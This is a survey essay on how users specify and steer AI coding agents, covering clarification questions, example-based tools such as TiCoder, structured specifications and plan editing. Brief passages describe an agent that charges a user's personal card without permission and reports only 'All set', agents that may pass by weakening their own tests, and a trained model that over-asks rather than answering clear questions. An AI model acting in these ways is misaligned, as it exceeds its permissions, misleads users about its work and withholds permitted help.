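Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, even when it didn't need to, and made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Encouraging a model in the prompt can change how often it asks, but doesn't reliably teach it to recognize when a question is needed.

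### Training models to clarify

Ordinary training may be part of the reason that models guess. When a developer rewards each reply separately, a finished draft looks more helpful than a question, because the benefit of the question appears only later in the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to fix this by rewarding a reply for how the conversation goes afterwards. For each candidate reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average of

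task success − penalty for length + engagement

over these simulated continuations. A question that leads to a better final document can now beat an immediate draft.

Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model in this way and had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The instructed model was slower than the trained one, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

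The trained model was less impressive at judging when to ask. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. By Horvitz's calculation, this tradeoff is good only if wrong guesses do enough harm to justify the unnecessary questions, and for quick factual questions they probably don't.

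A more recent method, *CLEAT* (2026), trains agents on the value of clarification. In one test, its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. This suggests training can make models ask much more often without asking about everything.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Questions can annoy users. Horvitz counted interruption as a drawback that varies with how absorbed the user is in something else. To limit the disruption, LookOut waited longer before interrupting someone who had just opened a long message, and it went away if the user ignored it.

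*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together seldom asked what an ambiguous expression referred to. They tended to act on a guess, and some of the ambiguities caused confusion later in the conversation. Language models sometimes did ask.

The better defence of asking is that a few good questions can do most of the work. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, had several models question a simulated user about 250 incomplete software problems before a separate coding agent attempted them:

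| Questions from | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full description supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5 and the trained model differed by only three problems, so the real gain is that users had to answer about two fewer questions. A larger share of the trained model's questions were about what had gone wrong, such as error messages, which seemed to help the coding agent most.

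Even so, the simulated user could answer only about 37% of either model's questions. In the earlier example, asking is worth 8 points only if the user knows the answer. If they don't, the system has interrupted them and still has to guess. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing.

The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could look up, copy or try. A user can easily answer "Which Python version?", but answering "What is the optimal version?" is the agent's job. The agent can also phrase a question as a test, such as by asking whether an empty list should produce an error.

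An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions, while Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked about six straight away and gained only slightly more information. The prompt in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of agents working for software clients, tells the agent to inspect the supplied files first, keep to one topic per message where possible and avoid generic questionnaires. It also warns that what the existing code does is not proof of what the client wants next.

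An AI can also ask only when the answer would change how the finished program behaves. For the TODO app, it would ask whether tasks need due dates, but not what to call the variable that stores them. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions this way and uses each reply to decide whether to ask another or stop. In tests with a limit of five questions, on agents built with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods.

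## Can examples and tests convey a goal better than prose?

An example can settle a point that the user's description left open, often one the user hadn't noticed. Prose is better for stating a general rule, provided the user knows the rule needs stating. Examples seem to work best when the software proposes them and the user only judges them, although people still make mistakes.

### One request, three programs

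In *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list of integers. This could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. A typical language model writes a program that keeps one copy and doesn't mention the alternative. A single input-output pair shows which meaning the user intends. If 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, the user wants both 2s dropped.

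The pair has to be well chosen, however. If the user had answered 1, 2, 3, 4 instead, the program could still either keep the original order or sort the numbers, because this list comes out the same both ways. The list 3, 1, 3, 2, which Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, use to tell the two orders apart, gives a different result for each reading:

| Reading of "remove duplicates" | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes | 3, 1, 3, 2 becomes |
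|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Keep one copy of each and sort them | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Drop every number that repeats | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

### Programming by example

In programming by example, the user supplies only pairs of inputs and outputs, and the software searches for a program that fits them. One of the best-known cases is FlashFill, a feature of Excel. According to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), FlashFill suits people who care about the rows in front of them and not about the program that FlashFill finds. They look over the results and add another example if something is wrong.

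A few examples usually fit many programs. Users want to give as few as possible, but software given too few may pick a program they didn't intend (*Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, 2023). Asking users for more examples only partly solves this. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, cite research in which users had difficulty supplying enough examples and covering the range of possible inputs. Negative examples seem especially hard. In the user study in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), participants describing text patterns to a program found it mentally demanding to think of text that a pattern should reject.

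Examples have a similar difficulty to prose. Someone who thinks of trying 3, 1, 3, 2 has probably already noticed that the order matters, and could have said so.

### How TiCoder chooses its questions

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues built a system called TiCoder that writes the examples itself and asks the user to judge them. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary English.
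2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, which may be wrong.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. TiCoder shows the user the most informative test and asks whether the expected output is right.
5. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that pass. The user can also answer "undefined" when the input makes no sense, such as a negative number for a square root function, and then TiCoder discards nothing.
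6. TiCoder repeats steps 4 and 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It returns the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

The programmer can keep the approved tests and run them again after later changes to the code.

The most informative test is the one that divides the candidates most evenly. TiCoder gives each test the score

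score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

where one group consists of the candidates that pass the test and the other of those that fail.

Suppose the model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Five keep the first copy of each number, four keep one copy of each and sort the list, and one drops every number that appears more than once. The test "3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 3, 1, 2" splits them 5–5 and scores 1. The test "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4" splits them 9–1 and scores 1/9. A test that all ten pass scores 0.

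TiCoder therefore asks about 3, 1, 3, 2 first, because either answer discards five candidates. With the 9–1 test, a "no" would remove nine candidates but a "yes" would remove only one. If the user says no to the first test, five candidates remain, and the second test now splits them 4–1, for a score of 0.25. If the user says no again, only the program that drops repeated numbers remains, even though it was the least common reading.

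The score can still favour an unhelpful question because it ignores candidates that crash. In one case, the top-ranked test scored 0.73 because 8 candidates passed it and 11 failed, although another 61 crashed. The input was an empty list, which the intended function couldn't handle either, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question didn't help.

### What happened when programmers used it

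The evidence from real users comes from *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 15 programmers, nine of them academics, three short Python problems each. For each problem they prepared five programs, one correct and four with bugs made by GPT-3.5, and the participant had to pick the correct program or report that none was correct.

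Every participant used a different assistant for each problem. The first displayed all five programs. The second showed two tests, asked whether each should pass or fail, and removed the programs whose results didn't match the answers. The third showed the test inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

| | No tests | Judge the output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
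| Self-reported cognitive load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the drop in cognitive load with both versions of TiCoder. The rise to 64% was not significant. The differences in time weren't either, so it is unclear whether TiCoder saves time, but there was no sign that judging the tests added time overall.

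Participants made more mistakes when they supplied an output than when they judged one. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown 0 as the answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

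The study gave TiCoder favourable conditions. The researchers chose tests that would catch one or two of the wrong programs, whereas in practice a model may not generate such a test. Participants who answered the tests correctly also had only three or four programs left to compare. Narrowing the choice is the purpose of the method, but it means some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose among rather than from understanding them better. The participants couldn't change the prompt or edit the code, which they would normally do.

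### A simulated user who never errs

To test TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference solution, a correct program that came with each problem. When TiCoder presented a test, they ran the reference solution and used its output in place of the user's answer. They used 591 short Python problems from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, and had each model write 100 candidate programs and 50 tests per problem.

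According to the abstract, first-try accuracy, the chance that the top-ranked program is correct, rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions; the introduction gives 45.73. The detailed results support neither figure. For the two OpenAI and two Salesforce models tested, the gains average about 38 points when the simulated user corrects wrong outputs and 33 points when it only answers yes or no.

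These are still large gains. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, first-try accuracy on MBPP rose from 48% to 68% after one yes-or-no question and to 82% after five. The model had written at least one correct program for 90% of the problems, so the main difficulty was identifying it. Accuracy could not exceed 90%, because TiCoder only selects from programs the model has already written.

A reference solution makes none of the errors that people make when they are tired or misread a question, and it can answer questions that would stump them, such as what the 100th prime number is. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound. The models are also old. OpenAI closed public access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023, and newer models get more of these short problems right on the first try, which leaves less for TiCoder to improve.

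### Examples against sentences

TiCoder uses examples to reject programs, but a user can also put examples in the prompt and hope the model works out the rule behind them. Liang and colleagues compared this approach with stating the rule in prose. They wrote 20 ambiguous requests, including "Remove duplicates from a list", and gave each one two acceptable rules, A and B. Models generally followed rule A by default. The researchers showed a model each request with three inputs, once with outputs that fitted rule A and once with outputs that fitted rule B, and tested the resulting programs on new inputs. In a separate condition, they stated the rule in a sentence.

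| Model | Followed rule B from examples | Followed rule B from a sentence | Followed both rules from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 89% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 65% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 32% | 43% | 11% |

Every model did better with the sentence than with the examples. The two largest could write every program requested in words, but often missed the same rule when they had to infer it from three examples. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer ones, so the best agents may well do better.

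The comparison also gives prose an advantage, because whoever wrote those sentences knew exactly which two readings to separate, and a real user often doesn't. The result mainly suggests that once an example has revealed an ambiguity, it is worth writing down the intended reading as a rule as well as keeping the example.

A further experiment supports using examples as a filter. For each of 180 problems, Liang and colleagues picked two sets of three tests, one good at catching faulty programs and one poor at it. The good sets caught 30 percentage points more of the faults in new faulty programs. But when the researchers put the tests in the prompt, the good sets made almost no difference to how often the model wrote a correct program.

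### Agents that write their own tests

Current coding agents can write and run tests on their own. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests before the code, then revises both as it runs them. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a system for building web applications turned written requirements into tests, tried each application in a browser as a user would, and reported failures to the coding agent. This raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points, provided the model was capable enough or the feedback was reliable.

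Tests like these help an agent build what it thinks the user asked for. They don't reveal a misunderstanding, because an agent that misreads "remove duplicates" can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the group that compared examples with sentences, adds that several candidate programs may agree because they share a misconception. If the agent can also edit its tests, it may pass only because it made a test easier.

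*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on Claude Code and asks the user yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each one. Fourteen programmers added one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with ordinary Claude Code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards they described from memory what their code did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code alone.

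The tests probably weren't the main reason. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests, and one found them too wordy to check. People went back to the list of decisions, which was in plain English. A programmer can take in "3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 3, 1, 2" at a glance, but a test of who may see which part of a website takes many lines of code. For features of that size, it may be better for users to approve short sentences and leave the tests to the agent.

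### Blurring every face but one

People who aren't trying to write a program can also use examples to convey their goals. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face except her own in a photo collection. She edits one photo to show what she wants. But in that photo she is smiling, blonde and standing on the far left, so the software might learn to blur everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde.

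Older systems would ask Alice to edit another photo, perhaps a crowded one. Socrates, a system by Barnaby and colleagues, instead describes an imaginary photo. In it, Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left, a second person is smiling but not blonde, and a third is blonde but not smiling. Socrates asks who should stay unblurred and offers up to four answers. Like TiCoder, it tries to choose a question where any answer will rule out many of the remaining programs.

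In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of the questions that asked them to produce an output. The gap was wider for photo editing, at 88% against 58%, because participants often overlooked or misidentified people in real photos. On this task, the multiple-choice questions took slightly longer than the output questions. The better format combined a concrete case with possible answers written in prose.

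### Where examples stop helping

A wrong answer can do more damage in TiCoder than in an ordinary conversation, because it discards every correct candidate. If a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all five of five questions right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More questions narrow down the candidates but also create more chances of discarding the correct ones, so users need to be able to skip a question they are unsure about.

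People may be much less than 90% accurate at spotting a bad test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function and a line of code stating something that should always be true of its output. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and were roughly equally confident in both cases. A statement about every possible input is harder to judge than a single input-output pair, so these results may overstate the danger for TiCoder. They apply more directly to systems that ask users to approve contracts or formal specifications.

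A system could reduce the number of judgements people have to make by asking only about tests whose correct output is in doubt. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, recommends comparing this approach with asking people to approve every test, to find out how many interruptions it takes to prevent an error.

Large programs are also harder to specify this way. TiCoder finds ambiguities by writing many complete programs and seeing where they disagree, and Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. Real software also changes files, stores data and does several things at once, so a single input and output may not capture what matters. A simple example can show that the TODO app should list a task due today above one due tomorrow, but showing what should happen if two people edit the same task at the same moment requires a more elaborate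 test.

Tests can't check some goals. Aporia can only record decisions about behaviour that a test can detect, so it could handle the order of the tasks but not a wish for the app to feel uncluttered. A screenshot of an app the user likes might convey that style better than a paragraph would, but the agent would still have no test to run, so the user would have to look at the result.

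## Do structured specifications help, and who checks them?

Structured specifications can catch bugs and make a coding agent's work cheaper. But there is little evidence that the long prose specifications now popular with programmers lead to better software. Only the user can say whether a specification describes what they want, but many users read only part of it.

### From tests to specialised languages

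Lahiri arranges specifications in a range, with tests at one end. All of them are precise enough for a computer to use, but they offer different guarantees:

| Kind | Example | What the computer does | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4 | Runs the program on that input | The program is right for that input |
| Code contract | Every number in the result appears exactly once in the input | Checks the condition each time the program runs | This run met the condition |
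| Logical contract | A similar rule, in a language built for proofs, such as Dafny | Tries to prove the rule from the code | The rule holds for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | The full format of a network message | Generates the program from the specification | The program matches the specification |

A system called 3DGen uses AI agents to translate written internet standards into a specialised language, which a compiler then turns into C or Rust code. It has done this for 20 message formats.

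All these guarantees concern whether the program matches the specification. If 3DGen's agents misread a standard, the compiler will produce code for the wrong format. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a simpler task. It was asked to write a Dafny specification and a program for removing every number that repeats, but it specified keeping one copy of each. Dafny's verifier accepted the program because the specification contained the same mistake.

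### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. A condition that is always true is sound but useless, because it rejects nothing.

Both properties depend on what the user wants, which no tool can look up. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore estimated them from tests. For soundness, a tool checked that the specification accepted the expected output of every test. For completeness, it altered those outputs, for instance by dropping a number from a list or inserting a random one, and counted how many of the altered versions the specification rejected:

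completeness = (altered outputs rejected) / (altered outputs tried)

Neither check needs a finished program, so a user could run both before an agent writes any code.

One of the specifications was for finding the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written two rules: every number in the result must appear in both lists, and no number may appear twice in the result. The researchers who built the dataset had rated this specification strong. Suppose the lists are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, so the right answer is 4, 5:

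| Output | GPT-4's specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 5 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 6 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4, 5, 6 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4, 5, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

Leaving the empty list aside, GPT-4's specification rejects three of the five altered outputs, for a completeness of 0.6. Lahiri's tool gave it the same score. The first rule allows only numbers that appear in both lists but doesn't require the result to include them, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Requiring that a number appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists fixes this, and takes a change of one symbol in Dafny.

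This mistake is easy to make. The code contract in the first table has the same gap, since an empty list contains no number that breaks the rule. Another specification the researchers had rated strong, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a million would usually pass.

For most of the 64 specifications that the tool could check, its scores agreed with the human ratings. But the scores depend on the quality of the tests. In three cases a sound specification failed because somebody had miscopied a test, such as one giving the cube of 5 as 25. The three tests for common elements also had no repeated numbers within a list, so they couldn't show whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 have one 2 in common or two. GPT-4 settled that question in its second rule, without anyone asking the user. An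 interactive system like TiCoder could ask, provided some of its candidate programs returned different results for such lists.

### One bug in eight

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested generated specifications on 525 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of past faults in large Java projects. GPT-4 and the open model StarChat read each function's documentation and wrote postconditions, which are conditions the function's output must satisfy. A postcondition caught a bug if the faulty code failed it and the corrected code passed.

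The models caught 64 of the bugs, or about one in eight. In one project, the documentation gave a maximum width for lines of text. GPT-4 turned this into a check on the length of every line, which the faulty code failed.

The total combines results from both models and two versions of the prompt, with ten attempts per function for each pairing of model and prompt. The best single pairing caught 47 bugs, or 9%. A developer looking for an unknown bug would also have no corrected code to help tell good postconditions from bad ones. In the best pairing, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% passed all the tests on the corrected code, so many of the alarms would have been false.

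The models also tended to write conditions that were true but weak. On a set of short Python problems, 47% of the GPT-4 postconditions the researchers classified included a check on the output's type, such as whether it was a whole number. On average, a type check caught only 14% of realistic faults, while a condition specifying what value part of the output must have caught 82%. These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably write better conditions.

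### Specifications in prose

Most programmers who write specifications for AI agents write them in English. In spec-driven development, the programmer and the agent prepare a description of the software before the agent writes the code. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 92% of them first appeared in 2026.

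A short request such as "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves many details unspecified. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, replaces it with a specification that allows JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB and lets only the uploader delete a photo.

Amazon's Kiro takes the user through three documents. The first lists requirements, each with acceptance criteria in a fixed form ("given" a situation, "when" an event happens, "then" a result should follow). The second describes the design, and the third breaks the work into tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change, followed by a specification, a technical plan and a task list. The user is supposed to review each document before the agent moves on.

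Lahiri points out that such specifications are still informal, so no tool can mechanically check code against them. A person can understand "only the uploader can delete a photo", but somebody has to turn it into tests and decide, for example, whether an administrator counts as an exception. Older tools such as Cucumber can run given-when-then scenarios as tests, but with Kiro and Spec Kit the agent usually writes the tests itself. Another agent can compare the code with the prose, but as Agarwal and colleagues note, an ambiguous requirement fits several programs, so the agent may approve code the user never wanted.

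That leaves the user's review as the main check on whether the specification is right. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. Agents wrote most of the specifications. Most of the 13 who only used such tools read the specifications partially or had other agents review them. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations that reviewed specifications as a team. In student projects described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), agents added at least 69% of the 277 specifications, and the students declared only 1% handwritten.

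An agent may therefore repeat the same misunderstanding in the specification, the code and the tests, and a user who skims the specification may miss their only chance to notice it.

### Is there evidence that it helps?

There isn't much evidence that structured specifications help. Most of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." It reported that runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long.

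Larger or more formal studies don't settle the question. A working paper by Hill covered 88,052 proposed code changes, but it counted signs of planning such as linked issues, rather than the documents that Kiro and Spec Kit produce. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers, which wasn't a controlled experiment. Piskala mentions controlled studies in which errors fell by "up to 50%", but that is the best result rather than the typical one.

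*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the format. Smékal wrote full specifications from the Spec Kit template for five repairs to existing Python projects, then removed sections and measured how the agent performed. The experiment took 2,700 runs, all with the model Kimi K3.

Removing sections from the specification had no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded. But the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a specification to help. The agent cost 29.7% more to run when it had only a short user story instead of the full specification.

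Concrete cases seemed to matter most. Removing the acceptance scenarios made the agent take 7% more steps, while removing the success criteria, which described the same behaviour in general terms, made no measurable difference. When Smékal set the model to think briefly, the cheapest prompt on four of the five tasks was the raw output of a failing test, with no specification. This fits the earlier evidence that a well-chosen example can help a lot.

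Smékal's specifications were accurate, and the costs don't include a person's time writing or reading them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to brief an agent when the goal is already known than about whether writing a specification helps people work out their goal. *SpecFirst* (2026) found that having a separate agent write a specification before coding began raised pass rates with every model tested, but it has a similar limit because benchmark tests defined success.

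Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of specifications may come mainly from the user thinking through the goal before delegating. They propose testing this by comparing agents that receive a specification, agents whose user writes one but withholds it, and agents whose user writes none. If the first two groups did equally well, a few minutes of planning might help as much as the specification itself.

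### The case against

The most obvious drawback is the extra reading. Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She wrote in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) that Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a modest feature that she would rather have reviewed the code. Practitioners have mostly responded by using the method selectively. Those in the study by Agarwal and colleagues commonly skipped it for bugs and small tasks.

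A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) said that reviewing code against a specification can be easier when the reviewer wrote the specification. That advantage seems likely to shrink when an agent drafts the specification and the user skims it.

Long documents can also overload the agent. In Böckeler's trial, Spec Kit correctly noted which classes (units of code) already existed, but the agent took the notes as instructions and created the classes again. The problem grows as old specifications accumulate. If a specification requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes and a later change makes it 60, an agent that reads the old file may change it back to 30. Implementation details go out of date especially quickly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that 78% of specifications in their sample of active projects contained such details, although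 the two most common tools advise against including them.

Böckeler also doubts that so much design should come before any code. Waterfall planning raises the same worry, because a team that completes the requirements and design before building anything may discover a mistake only at the end. The comparison is partly unfair, since an agent can draft a specification in minutes and rebuild a feature soon after the specification changes. But fast revision helps only if users look at early results and go back to the specification.

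### Can a specification be finished first?

Structured specifications probably don't help with many goals. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine people to judge a language model's outputs with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. Most worked on a prompt for picking out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

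Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. One participant, who hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

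Someone who adds a criterion has learned something about their goal, but someone who loosens one from "all" to "most" may just be settling for what the model can do. A tool that automatically updates a specification from a user's grades could mistake the second kind of change for the first. It would be safer to show the user the proposed change and the outputs that prompted it.

The study was small, but there is now large-scale evidence that standards also change over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and can vote that both are bad. Among models that hadn't changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose when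 they tracked individual voters by network address.

People's preferences between the two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. A requirement that a summary be "clear enough" may therefore become stricter in a year, while the meaning of "at least as clear as this example" should change less. However, the votes were on chatbot answers, and nobody has shown that software requirements drift at a similar rate.

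*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used fixed examples in a similar way. Participants rated research ideas in two rounds, with some control ideas included in both. The researchers could then subtract the change in each person's ratings of the control ideas from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

Users who discover criteria from outputs still face the problem of completeness. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, notes that the criteria must eventually combine into rules that cover every input, including ones the user hasn't seen.

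How much a user can specify in advance depends on the requirement. Before seeing any code, they can probably decide who may delete a photo, but the layout of the photo page can wait for a first draft. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

When users change their criteria, their earlier approvals can also become outdated. Several of EvalGen's users went back and corrected earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades. If a user of a coding agent likewise sticks to earlier decisions for consistency, the specification will preserve a standard they no longer hold.

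## How can users see and steer what an AI is doing?

Users can steer an AI by intervening while it generates something, editing its plan, making choices when it pauses, or stopping it and taking over. These techniques seem to work best for decisions that depend on the user's preferences. They are less reliable for catching the AI's mistakes, because people tend to approve what the AI shows them even when it is wrong.

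### When the result is right but the means are wrong

Long and Chilton ask whose card an agent may charge, and imagine a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay with the company's account, but the account has expired. It then pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The user has the right flight but doesn't know whose money paid for it.

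How an AI does a task can also matter for safety. A coding agent might produce the same code whether it tests a repair on a spare copy of a company's database or on the only copy. Besides cost, Terry and colleagues mention users who want to write part of a TODO app themselves to learn programming.

Some users also care about authorship. PhD students interviewed for *Cocoa* (2024), which presents a planning tool for researchers, wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that in reading and trying things out, "the process is as helpful as the final result". Another worried about losing a sense of ownership if the AI made the important decisions.

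Someone who only wants to rule out certain means, such as copying code without attribution, doesn't need to control each step. The traveller could likewise forbid the personal card at the start, but few people would think to forbid a card they didn't expect the agent to find. Having the traveller approve the payment when it came up would cover surprises, but only if the agent named the card, because most people would say yes to "Complete this booking?"

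### Changing the generation itself

The most direct way to steer a model is to change what guides it while it works. PromptPaint, an image generator by Chung and Adar (2023), in *PromptPaint*, lets people handle prompts like paints. The system turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that guides the image. The user can drag up to three prompts together on a palette and pick a point between them, and the system uses a weighted average:

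guidance = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is the vector of a prompt, and each w increases as the chosen point gets closer to that prompt. A point nearer to "cat" than to "dog" gives a more catlike animal.

Users can also swap prompts during generation. A diffusion model's early steps mostly settle the shapes and colours of a picture, and its later steps fill in the details. Someone who starts with "banana on the ground" and switches to "a futuristic car" can get a car shaped like a banana. Users can also stop, go back to an earlier step and continue with another prompt. Terry and colleagues count only swapping as process alignment, because blending prompts changes what the user is asking for.

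Eight hobbyists and novices tried PromptPaint's four main functions for ten minutes each. Six thought that swapping produced interesting mixtures, but five found it hard to use, and it received the lowest average rating for control. The group was too small to rank the functions reliably, but it is fairly clear why swapping was hard. Users had to decide when to swap while the image was still partly noise, so they couldn't see enough to time it well.

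Chung and Adar suggest that a model could instead start with a coarse, pixelated picture and gradually sharpen it. A user who noticed a patch of blonde hair could recolour it before the model added detail. Chung and Adar didn't compare PromptPaint with other tools, so it is unclear whether any of this leads to pictures people like better.

### Editing a plan before it runs

Agents are easier to steer than image generators in one respect, because they can describe their steps in words. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Before acting, the agent lists its planned steps in plain English. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in the chat, and the agent waits until they accept the plan.

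Suppose a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user believes that only Microsoft sells the official charger, they can change that step. The request was clear, but the user knew something useful about how to carry it out.

Cocoa goes further by letting the user assign each step to themselves or the agent. For example, the agent might search for papers, the user might pick the best ones, and the agent might then look for related work. The user can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to the user. They can also correct a step's output, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers, before the agent builds on it.

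Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on an open question from one of their own projects, and a chatbot with the same model and search tools on a question from another. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chatbot. Ease of use didn't differ significantly, and the median rating for the usefulness of the results was 3.5 for both.

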